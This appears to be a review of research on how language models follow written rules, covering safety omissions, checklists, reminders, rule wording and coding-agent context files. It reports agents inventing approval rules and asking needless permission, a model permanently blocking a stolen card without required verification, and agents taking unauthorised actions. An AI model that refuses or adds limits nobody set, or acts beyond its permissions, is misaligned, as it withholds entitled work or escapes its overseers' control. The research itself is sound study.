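In one of Cahyono's scenarios, a user with a petrol generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator out of the rain. A good answer warns about carbon monoxide. To test two remedies for leaving out this kind of warning, Cahyono made the omission more likely by describing the user in the prompt as anxious and fond of short answers, and by having the user ask the model to keep it simple.

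One remedy was a one-line instruction to keep anything that might change the user's choice or that mattered for their safety, finances or legal situation, and to say so if details had been left out. The other remedy used two calls to the model. In the first, the model listed one to three points the user had to know, without seeing the user's preferences. In the second, it wrote a simple answer that had to include those points.

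Each cell below shows the share of answers that left out a critical fact, then the share that did so with no sign that anything was missing.

| Model | No remedy | One-line instruction | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.58 / 0.05 | 0.44 / 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.19 / 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.37 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.01 |
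| GPT-6 Luna | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.01 |

The models were better at following the part of the one-line instruction about admitting gaps than the part about avoiding them. In each cell, the first figure minus the second is the share of answers with an admitted gap. For Gemini, silent omissions fell from 54% to 5% of answers, while admitted gaps rose from 14% to 53%. GPT-6 Luna left out critical facts exactly as often as before, but admitted it more often.

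If an answer leaves details out, it's better to include a note about the omission, because the user then knows to ask for more. But if the note mentions only "some details", the user won't know that one of them is about carbon monoxide.

The two-call method, which first decides what the answer has to include, restored more of the content than the instruction did in four of the five models. Claude Haiku 5.5 did about equally well with either. Without the stored preferences and the request for simplicity, the models' omission rates ranged from 4% to 16%, and no model got back down to its own rate. Silent omissions were nearly absent partly because the second call told the model to add a line saying that the user could ask for more details.

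It is unclear which part of the two-call method helped. The method used an extra call, kept the user's preferences out of the first one, and may have produced longer answers. Length could matter a great deal. In a separate analysis that didn't cover the two remedies, Cahyono found that models with stored user preferences or traits left out critical facts 14 points more often overall, but only 3 points more often in answers of the same length.

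The size of the error shift is also uncertain. Two language models judged the answers, and they agreed only slightly better than chance on whether an answer admitted a gap. Cahyono counted an omission as silent only if neither judge saw an admission, so cases where the judges disagreed count as admitted gaps. The direction of the shift looks more certain, because admitted gaps rose in all five models.

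The restored facts may not have changed what users would do. GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer. Its plans were harmful or uninformed 21% of the time with no remedy and 20% of the time with the two-call method. But Luna could use its own knowledge to fill gaps that many people couldn't.

### Checking before the answer or after it

Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Answer*, combined both kinds of check. Their method, QERA, has the model write a checklist from the conversation, answer the request, and then use the same list to find and repair mistakes. They tested it on 405 tasks built on personal material, such as group chats and fitness logs.

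One of these tasks is a clear case of instruction neglect. The user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned that they weren't comfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models that Qi and colleagues tested answered in chess notation. QERA's checklist included the earlier remark, and two of the four models solved the task when given the checklist.

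Across all the tasks, QERA raised the share of replies that met every criterion from 14.6% to 21.0%, averaged over the four models. The best of three other methods reached 18.2%. Two of those methods used more tokens than QERA and still did worse, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

Qi and colleagues then measured what each part of QERA contributed, using GPT-6-Luna. The largest gain came from a fixed set of general instructions, which needs no extra call and raised the share of criteria met by 3.8 points. These instructions told the model, for example, to read later corrections, include every item that qualified and show the figures behind each total. The checklist written for the particular request added 1.6 points. Together these two parts made up 89% of the total gain. Checking after the answer mainly improved numbers.

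A bad checklist item can cause new mistakes. Qi and colleagues found that a question the user never implied makes the model hedge, narrow its answer or change the format, so QERA uses code to delete items that the user's words don't support. Similarly, if the refund agent's checklist included a question about whether the customer had sent a photo of the product, the agent might start demanding photos that the shop's rules don't require.

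When a model reviews a finished answer, it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review and revise their own answers. On logic puzzles, where a model can easily check a solution against the stated conditions, the review removed about two thirds of the errors on average and made at most 2.1% of answers wrong that had been right. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. The study compared the revised answers only with the first ones, so the gains on puzzles may partly come from the extra computation.

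This evidence suggests that a final check should work better for some of the refund agent's rules than for others. The question "Is today within 30 days of delivery?" resembles the puzzles, because the agent can check its answer against a date. The agent has much less to check against when the question is "Does this customer deserve a goodwill refund?", so a second look could make the decision worse as easily as better.

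A general instruction to check the rules may also do little. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) restarted three models from the same points in simulated bank conversations, with and without an instruction to identify the user's authorized goal, the requirements that applied and any evidence still needed before acting. The comparison covered only four starting points, with three tries per model under each condition. Guo and colleagues don't report separate violation rates for the two conditions, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

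In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, after a report of a stolen card, Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped the required verification and permanently blocked the card in all three tries without the instruction and all three with it. The instruction named no particular rule, so the model still had to identify verification as the required first step. Guo and colleagues didn't test a checklist that specifically mentioned verification.

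## Do reminders restore compliance, and what do they cost elsewhere in the answer?

A reminder requires less of the model than a checklist, because the model only has to read it, and the developer may only have to write one sentence. The most striking gains in compliance come from a comparison that changed much more than the reminder. Better-controlled comparisons mostly show gains of a few percentage points, and in one set of maths tests, models given their rules a second time also got more answers wrong.

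### Forgetting a rule while doing something else

Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for remembering to do something planned at the right moment, such as buying milk on the way home. People do this less reliably when another task occupies them. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tests whether language models behave similarly. The analogy covers only behaviour, because the rule stays in the model's context window throughout.

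Mittal took 90 requests from IFEval, a public benchmark of rules that code can check. There were six requests for each of 15 kinds of rule, such as writing everything in capitals, avoiding commas, using an exact number of bullet points and ending with a set phrase. Mittal then added a second task to each request: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five arithmetic word problems. Three models answered more than 8,000 prompts in total.

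A second version, which Mittal calls the reminder format, put the rule first under the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION". The task followed, and the prompt ended with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above."

Each cell below shows compliance with the ordinary prompt, then with the reminder format.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
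| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% / 93.3% | 83.0% / 92.2% | 87.8% / 92.2% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% / 94.8% | 77.4% / 92.2% | 86.2% / 93.3% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% / 94.8% | 78.5% / 91.5% | 81.9% / 90.0% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% / 95.6% | 84.4% / 100% | 84.4% / 100% |
| News summary | 77.5% / 98.4% | 78.9% / 100% | 86.8% / 100% |

With the ordinary prompt, every added task lowered compliance, though for Llama the drop was sometimes only one or two points. More extra work didn't always reduce it further, since DeepSeek and Llama complied more often with three arithmetic problems than with one. The table omits the five-problem condition because Mittal gives two different sets of figures for it. The main results show drops of 17 to 19.5 points, while the appendix shows drops of 3.8 for o4-mini, 20.7 for DeepSeek and 1.9 for Llama.

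Compliance fell much more for some kinds of rule than for others. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek's compliance with rules about a set closing phrase fell by 50 points. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall, and compliance with the ban on commas fell only for DeepSeek, by 11 points. These figures are rough because Mittal used only six requests for each kind of rule.

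Mittal suggests that models obey a ban because it applies to every word they write, whereas a required closing phrase becomes relevant only after hundreds of words about something else. If so, the refund agent would be more likely to skip its rule to log a case before closing it than to break a ban on a phrase. But Mittal tested only single exchanges. Other tests have found that models follow prohibitions less reliably over long conversations, so developers may need to repeat the rules during them.

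### What else the reminder format changed

Mittal read 187 replies in which the model got the added task right but broke a formatting rule that it had followed without that task. In one, the user asked for a rap about Alexander the Great that ended with "Peace!", with no words after it, and then asked for a news summary. o4-mini ended the rap with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The checker counted this as a failure, although a person might also have thought the rule applied only to the rap.

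By Mittal's descriptions, 169 of the 187 failures belong to four types in which the model applied the rule to only part of the reply. Some of these rules were unambiguous. One request said not to use commas "in your response", and DeepSeek avoided them when it rewrote a sentence but neglected the rule in the arithmetic that followed, where it used two. The closing-phrase failures look more like misunderstandings of what the rule covered.

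The reminder format removes this problem because it drops the original task of writing the rap. The model gets only the rule and the news article, so the rule clearly covers the whole reply. Replies were also about half as long for the trivia questions (248 tokens versus 558) and the news summaries (309 versus 603), which gave the models fewer chances to break the rule.

The main comparison therefore can't show how much the closing reminder contributed. Mittal acknowledges that the format combines several changes and that the study doesn't separate them. Models also usually scored higher with the reminder format than with no added task. Mittal takes this as a sign that the format is a better way to write prompts, but we would also expect higher scores if the test had become easier.

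### Switching only the reminder on and off

A smaller experiment in the same study is a cleaner test. Each prompt asked for a short text on a neutral topic and included one, two, three or five formatting rules and zero, one or three arithmetic problems. Mittal tested each of the 12 combinations on ten prompts that ended with a reminder and ten that did not.

The reminder raised all-rules compliance by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, or about seven, three and two more successes out of 120 prompts. Results varied widely across combinations of rules and problems. The reminder raised o4-mini's compliance by 25 points with three rules and one arithmetic problem, but lowered it by 20 points with two rules and three problems. Mittal concludes that one general reminder becomes unreliable when it has to cover several rules. But each combination had only ten prompts,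 so a 20-point loss is two prompts, and much of the variation could be chance.

The number of rules mattered far more than the reminder did. The table shows all-rules compliance, averaged over prompts with and without the reminder.

| Model | One rule | Two rules | Three rules | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99.0% | 92.5% | 80.6% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.3% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
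| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |

The results for prompts with only one rule cast further doubt on the main comparison. Llama always followed the rule, even without a reminder, and o4-mini must have followed it about 98% of the time or more without one, so a reminder could barely improve compliance. This suggests that clear scope and shorter replies produced much of the recovery in the main comparison. The evidence is indirect, though, because this experiment left out four kinds of rule that were hard to combine with others, including the closing-phrase rule.

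The smaller experiment is also partial evidence against the idea that models forget whatever is due last. It kept one rule about the end of the answer, which required a postscript. DeepSeek always wrote one, Llama wrote one 98.6% of the time, and o4-mini wrote one only 77.8% of the time. DeepSeek did worst on rules that required a set number of highlighted sections or bullet points.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests a more specific reminder. For a request for an itinerary without commas, for example, the only change to the prompt was the added sentence "Ensure the answer does not use any commas". The paper mainly studies the effect of writing the same reminder into the model's reasoning instead. For R1-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, this raised compliance by 6.7 points over the plain prompt but by only 1.9 over the prompt with the reminder.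 The reminder in the prompt therefore seems to have raised compliance by about five points by itself.

### Wrong answers

Mittal also measured whether the models got the added tasks right. In the study's most dramatic result, o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy was 93% on one problem with no formatting rule and 27% on three problems with both a rule and a reminder. Mittal didn't test three problems without a rule, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the rule, the reminder and the two extra problems. o4-mini also scored about twice as high on five problems (53.7%) as on three, which is hard to explain if formatting was simply using up its capacity.

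The losses were much smaller on one arithmetic problem, where the amount of arithmetic was the same. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. These losses combine the effects of the rule and the reminder, which can't be separated because Mittal has no accuracy figures for the same rule without the reminder.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 6 to 10 points, but the scoring may explain part of the drop. If a reply didn't contain a phrase like "The answer is (B)", the checking program took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer. In a reply written entirely in capitals, that letter could come from an ordinary word. Accuracy barely changed on trivia questions, where the program ignored capitalisation.

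Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, came closer to measuring how much the reminder itself harms the rest of the answer, because the model was given the rules whether or not it was later reminded of them. They used 420 maths problems, each with one to three rules that code could check, such as including a keyword or avoiding capital letters. When the model reached the end of its reasoning, they added the word "Wait" and repeated the rules before it wrote its answer.

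They also ran the same problems without any rules, so readers can separate the effect of having rules from the effect of repeating them. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | No rules | Rules stated once | Rules repeated after the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.6% | 70.0% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.9% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 52.9% | 51.9% | 30.0% |

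For Qwen3-32B, repeating the rules reduced accuracy more than introducing them had, but it raised all-rules compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%. The small DeepSeek model's compliance rose from 17.1% to 21.7%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's accuracy fell by 22 points, while its per-rule compliance rose only from 32.3% to 33.1%.

This error shift could still be worth accepting. If correctness and compliance were independent, the share of replies that were both correct and fully compliant would have risen from about 31% to 38% for Qwen3-32B and stayed at about 5% for the small DeepSeek model. Someone who needs the right number more than the right format would be worse off with either model.

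It is uncertain how much the reminder itself lowers accuracy, because the added "Wait" also prolongs the reasoning, and Fu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy with "Wait" alone. In a separate test on the small DeepSeek model, per-rule compliance fell as they added "Wait" more times, so "Wait" probably doesn't explain the gains in compliance, but it could explain some of the wrong answers. Chance could also account for part of Qwen3-32B's six-point loss on 420 problems.

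Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the rule and the answer, a problem that a late reminder would correct. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) measures how strongly models attend to the words of a rule and finds that reasoning seems to shift attention away from them. This may partly explain why reasoning can reduce compliance.

Average compliance can also hide changes in which rules a model follows. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared models with their reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved compliance with rules that needed counting or coordination across the whole answer, but worsened it for rules about exact wording or form, which a single stray token can break. The average hardly changed for one family of models, Qwen3. A developer who adds a reminder should therefore check each kind of rule separately.

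A reminder doesn't always reduce answer quality. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* also tested reminders on tasks where the model had to ignore stray instructions in its data. With the reminder, R1-Qwen-32B ignored 46.2% of the stray instructions, up from 34.8%. When the data contained no stray instructions, the reminder lowered the quality scores of four models by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. But a language model gave those scores, and such ratings may not reflect a loss of content.

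### Thinner answers

A model can follow a rule and give a worse answer because of it. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added trivial bans to 40 ordinary requests, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms". The bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the" and linking words like "however". The researchers checked compliance with code and found that the models usually obeyed.

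The researchers tested four older models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. Language models acted as judges, comparing each answer written under a ban with one the same model wrote without it, and rating how comprehensive each was. Ratings were 14% to 48% lower under the ban, depending on the model and the judge. The judges preferred the unrestricted answer overall in 77% to nearly 100% of comparisons. Banning commas cut Llama's average answer from 685 tokens to 297.

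A developer should read Mittal's result on bans more cautiously, because the bans on commas and words that held so well there are the same kind that made these answers shorter. A test that checks only for commas would count each shortened answer as a success.

Rating each answer alone also missed most of the loss in quality. For Llama, the judge's scores fell by 3.5% on average when it saw one answer at a time, but by 23.4% when it saw the two side by side. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that a short answer can be accurate and well written, so a judge has no reason to mark it down until it sees what is missing. The two methods also scored somewhat different qualities, so seeing both answers doesn't account for the whole gap. Side-by-side judges may also overrate length and formatting, which would make the loss look larger than it was for a reader.

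The models could often have written more. In a smaller test with ten requests, the researchers had three of the models answer freely and then rewrite the answer under the ban. Each figure below is the restricted answer's length as a share of the unrestricted answer's length, averaged over the bans on commas and on "the".

| Model | Ban in the original request | Free draft, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
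| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models plan a shorter answer when the prompt includes the ban, even though they could write a full one. For Qwen this is only partly true, because some of its rewrites without commas were four words or fewer. The test measured only length, so it doesn't show whether the longer rewrites kept the same information.

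As further evidence of planning, the researchers could predict an answer's length from the model's internal state before it wrote the first word. The prediction was most accurate for Qwen, whose answers shrank the most. But that is partly automatic, because if bans make a model's answers much shorter, any signal that a ban is present will also predict length.

The cause seems to be the training that makes models helpful. The researchers ran the same test on versions of the three open models without that training and found only small and inconsistent effects. They suggest that the training teaches models a few standard layouts for a good answer, and that banning a common element makes those layouts unusable.

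None of these tests used agents or newer models. A shop is unlikely to ban commas in a refund agent's replies, but it might ban exclamation marks or phrases that sound like legal advice. Before it does, it should compare replies with and without the ban, checking for missing facts as well as forbidden words. The study didn't test whether reminding a model of a ban makes it leave out even more.

### Needless requests for approval

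Vague text about permissions can also lead an agent to act on rules that don't exist. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, ran agents on simulated tasks such as updating customer records, publishing reports and fixing code. Each task had a hidden ledger that listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed approval from a named person. The system prompt explained how to ask for approval, but its sentence "Some actions need approval" didn't name the actions.

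Agents often filled the gap with a guess. In one run, the ledger allowed the agent to publish a draft on an internal wiki without asking anyone. But when the harness replaced the conversation with the agent's own summary, the summary listed "request approval to publish the draft on internal-wiki" as a next step. The agent had in effect written itself a reminder of a rule it had invented. Chu restarted the task from that summary four times, and the agent asked for approval every time. When Chu replaced the approval step with neutral text, the agent asked only once.

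However, removing the invented rule from a summary didn't work reliably. In a planned test on new tasks, agents asked for approval in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 with the neutral text, which omitted the rule. That difference could easily be due to chance. When Chu rewrote the sentence to state the true permission, agents asked in 43 runs. In many of these runs, the agent had earlier asked to act on the wrong target, and the harness had rejected the request. Removing the false rule still didn't give the agent the name of the right target.

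Chu then changed the system prompt itself. The new sentence read, "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it." Two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, ran the same tasks with each version. The first two rows cover the tasks Chu used to develop the experiment, and the others cover new tasks.

| Outcome | Runs per version | "Some actions need approval" | Precise sentence |
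|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about an allowed action, original tasks | 1,920 | 278 | 112 |
| Asked about an action that needed approval, original tasks | 1,920 | 1,030 | 1,015 |
| Asked about an allowed action, new tasks | 3,840 | 485 | 178 |
| Asked about an action that needed approval, new tasks | 3,840 | 2,205 | 2,199 |
| Took an unauthorised action, new tasks | 3,840 | 244 | 260 |
| Completed the task, new tasks | 3,840 | 2,771 | 2,866 |

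Needless requests fell by about 60% on both sets of tasks, while necessary requests hardly changed. This is better evidence than a fall in requests alone, which could mean that the agents had become careless. The small rise in unauthorised actions could be due to chance, but Chu notes that the experiment wasn't designed to rule out a decline in safety.

The precise sentence reduced needless requests on the new tasks far more for gpt-oss-20b (from 192 to 18) than for Qwen3-8B (from 293 to 160). Both models still mentioned approval in their first step about as often as before, so the sentence seems to have changed what they concluded about approval, not whether they considered it.

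The precise sentence contains more information than the vague one, so the experiment doesn't prove that the vague sentence caused the needless requests. The precise sentence was true in these tasks only because the rules or the user's request named every action that needed approval. If the shop's staff knew that a manager had to approve large refunds but nobody had written this down, the precise sentence could stop the refund agent from asking for approval when it should. The shop would first have to add the missing rule to the prompt, including the refund amount above which it applied.

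## Do the wording, position and length of written rules matter?

The precise sentence that Chu tested worked at least partly because it gave the agents new information. Much common advice on writing prompts is meant to improve results without adding information, such as keeping the file short, putting the important rule at the top or bottom, using bullet points, and saying what to do instead of what to avoid. In tests of this advice with simple rules, the length and layout of the file have made little detectable difference. The wording of a rule has sometimes made a very large difference, but the best wording depends on the model.

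### Length, position and contradictions

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, gave Claude Code a rule that a program could check. The agent had to put the comment "// @tracked" at the start of every function (a named block of code that does one job) it wrote or changed. The context file included the explanation that an audit system needed the comment. Agents in sessions without a context file wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so its presence shows that an agent was following the rule.

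McMillan ran 1,650 sessions in all. The main comparisons used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 sessions for each version of the files, spread over five coding tasks. The percentages below are the share of functions that had the marker.

| What changed | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 lines: 60.0%; 100 lines: 65.2%; 250 lines: 67.7%; 500 lines: 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2: 67.7%; line 63: 63.2%; line 128: 64.0%; line 187: 64.0%; line 250: 61.8% |
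| Number of files | One: 67.7%; two: 68.2%; four: 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent: 63.7%; present: 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable after McMillan corrected for the number of comparisons. For length and contradictions, McMillan also found positive evidence of no effect, using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". The data favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradictions. Under other assumptions about how large a real effect would be, the ratios ranged from about 5 to 1 to about 50 to 1.

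The study did not detect an effect of a rule's position or the number of files, but this does not show that there is none. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than on line 2, with a margin of error of about 5.9 points either way, so the true drop could be anything from zero to almost 12 points. McMillan's claim that the study rules out effects larger than about 6 points therefore seems too strong.

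A 250-line file is two to three thousand tokens long, which is also short for a test of position. Earlier research found that models use material in the middle of their context less well, but the texts in those studies were much longer.

Studies haven't found a consistent best position for a rule within a list either. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were better at following rules near the start of a list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with rules near the end. But *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled the rules so that no kind of rule always came first, and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in compliance.

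A long file can still cause trouble if its length comes from having many rules. McMillan measured compliance with one rule and padded the file with material typical of real projects. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, instead asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules at once, most of them about words to include or avoid. With 10 rules, the models followed every rule in 59% to 94% of essays. With 40 rules they did so in 9% to 31%, and with 80 rules in 2% or fewer.

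This is partly because occasional slips add up over a long list. A developer whose file is too long should therefore gain more by removing unimportant rules than by trimming the text around them.

Compliance with McMillan's marker rule didn't fall even when a second file contradicted it by telling the agent not to put comments inside functions. *ConInstruct* (2025), by contrast, reports that adding a conflicting rule made models less likely to follow the original one. It also reports that the later a rule appeared, the more likely models were to follow it.

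McMillan's setup may have favoured the marker rule, which specified an exact comment and used the word "MUST", whereas the contradicting rule was a general point of style. The line that loaded the second file was also at the top of the main file, so the contradicting rule may have reached the model first. Contradictions still do harm, because every marker the agent added broke the other rule.

The task mattered more than anything McMillan changed in the files. The agent marked 71.3% of functions when it built a new dashboard but 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. The two tasks differ in many ways, so it isn't clear what caused the gap. The model mattered too. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 marked 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7%.

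McMillan also checked for an error shift by comparing compliance with code quality. Sessions with more markers passed about as many tests as other sessions on the same task, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate drop in the number of tests passed.

### Slipping during a session

McMillan noticed a pattern that the study hadn't set out to test. The more functions the agent had already written in a session, the less likely it was to mark the next one. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function.

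Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 90% compliance means odds of 9 to 1. Ten more functions would multiply those odds by 0.944 ten times, which gives about 5 to 1, or 83.5%. This assumes a steady decline, but the real one wasn't steady. When the agent added a login system, compliance fell and then recovered, with no overall decline. On the dashboard task, the ratio was 0.831 per function, so ten more functions would take the same agent from 90% to about 59%.

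About two thirds of sessions had at least one miss, and the first typically came early, at the fourth function. The agent still marked 55% of the functions that came after its first miss, so it hadn't completely lost track of the rule.

The kind of code also changed as sessions went on, which may explain part of the pattern. On the dashboard task, the agent marked 98% of functions in component files (reusable parts of a page) when they were among the first three it wrote, but only 14% when they were the 16th or later. In files for whole pages and layouts, compliance stayed high throughout.

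A pattern found after looking at the data needs a separate test. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran a preplanned test of whether coding agents follow a rules file less closely in later steps of a task, and the result was inconclusive. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule during a session but didn't test them.

### One rule in four sentences

McMillan used the same wording throughout. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, kept the rule and its position the same and changed only the wording. They borrowed the marker rule, adapted it to the Python language, and added it as the last line of real projects' context files. They then ran 86 programming tasks three times with each of four sentences:

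- The direct sentence began "Add the comment" and covered "every Python function you add or modify".
- The sentence with a reason added "because our code-audit system uses this marker to identify agent-touched functions".
- The conditional sentence began "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment".
- The "never ... without" sentence began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

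A session counted as compliant only if the agent marked every function it wrote or changed, which is a stricter measure than McMillan's.

| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | "Never ... without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
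| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Wording made a detectable difference for every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied. The other three models complied less often with the conditional sentence than with either the direct sentence or the one that gave a reason.

The size of the effect varied widely, even within one harness. Compliance ranged from 64.2% to 78.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 17.3% to 71.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. A team using the "never ... without" sentence with Opus could lose most of its compliance by switching to the cheaper Sonnet. Giving a reason made no detectable difference for Opus, lowered compliance by 22 points for Sonnet, and tripled it for gpt-oss-120b.

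The "never ... without" sentence, which Tsuchida and colleagues call prohibitive, is a requirement, because the agent can comply only by adding something. Its poor results therefore don't show whether agents obey rules that only forbid something.

It isn't clear why the conditional sentence did worse. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook a conditional rule more easily because they first have to judge whether the condition applies. But the direct sentence contains the same condition, in the words "you add or modify".

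Other differences between the sentences could matter just as much. The direct sentence and the one with a reason refer to "every" function, while the other two refer to "a" function. A session failed if even one function was unmarked. The two more successful sentences also start with the action the agent has to take. The study tested only one sentence for each style, so it can't separate these explanations.

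The rule was a trivial marker unrelated to the programming task. Compliance might depend less on wording when a rule has an obvious purpose, such as checking a customer's identity. The 86 tasks also came from only ten projects, so the statistical tests may make the differences look more certain than they are.

Many useful rules have to be conditional. The refund agent can't apply the 30-day limit without checking whether 30 days have passed. At most, the finding is a reason to avoid unnecessary conditions.

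On qwen-code, neither model exceeded 21% with any sentence, so wording wasn't the main problem there. The rule probably reached gpt-oss-120b, because agents don't add this marker by chance. Tsuchida and colleagues ran both models only on qwen-code, so they can't tell whether the model or the harness caused the low scores.

### Commands and announcements

Wording can also change whether a model treats a rule as binding. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as a company's purchasing agent, choosing a supplier of printer toner. Suppliers with an environmental certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the system prompt said that a state regulation "now requires" certified suppliers, ten of the models always chose one, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of tries.

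A neutral version contained only an announcement that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases. With this wording, compliance ranged from 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 40%. In a separate test, compliance also fell sharply for Grok and DeepSeek models when the verb changed from "expects" to "recommends".

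These figures are rough, because each rests on at most 25 tries. Some of the drop may also come from agents reasonably interpreting the wording rather than neglecting the rule, since a recommendation is normally optional and an announcement doesn't tell anyone to do anything. Developers should therefore say when a rule is compulsory.

Extra explanation can also reduce compliance. When the prompt kept "now requires" but added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Five of the models still complied every time.

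### Negative wording

Prompt writers often hear that they should phrase rules positively. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice by asking models to answer 100 simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, varying only the sentence that stated the length. The table gives average compliance for nine models, and for two of them separately.

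| Instruction | Nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 54.9% | 80.7% | 49.3% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" | 48.2% | 64.3% | 34.7% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" | 36.7% | 35.7% | 21.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 33.8% | 83.0% | 5.0% |

Zhan and colleagues found that the "avoid" sentence did 21 points worse than the short command. A positive sentence that also ended with the number did 18 points worse than the command, and the "avoid" sentence did only 2.9 points worse than the positive one. Length and position within the sentence therefore explain much of the apparent effect of negation, although the sentences differ in too many ways to say exactly how much.

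The averages also combine opposite results. The "avoid" sentence was the best of the four for Claude Opus 4.8 and by far the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Another comparison, which tested six sentences on 11 models, gives further reason to doubt that negatives are the problem. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did about as well as the plain command (50.1% against 49.5%), despite its double negative. "Do not use more or fewer than N words" reached only 39.0%. The three best sentences all contain "exactly N words", so stating the target plainly may matter more than avoiding negatives.

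Misleading wording doesn't seem to explain the drops in compliance. Five people agreed every time that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" called for exactly N words, but the models complied with it 12 percentage points less often than with the plain command.

Negative wording did more harm when the models had to use a given keyword exactly once. Average compliance for six models fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 44.3% with an "avoid" version. Across seven models, including one that did poorly throughout, the share of answers that omitted the keyword rose from 22.8% to 58.9%.

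For answers in JSON, a strict data format, average compliance was higher with the "avoid" version (20.6% against 13.1%), but only because GPT-4o mini rose from 7.0% to 55.0%. Without that model, average compliance was slightly lower with the "avoid" version.

### Sentences, tags and tables

Prompt-writers also disagree about format. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) hoped that compressing rules into short tags would save money and improve compliance. Each of 12 programming tasks came with six rules, two of which went against what models usually do. Tang wrote the rules as full sentences, short phrases or tags. The tag for "Do not use Tailwind CSS", for example, was "NO_TW".

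| Format | Average length of the rules | Compliance, all rules | Compliance, rules against habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 428 characters | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Short phrases | 154 characters | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| Tags | 122 characters | 97.2% | 91.5% |

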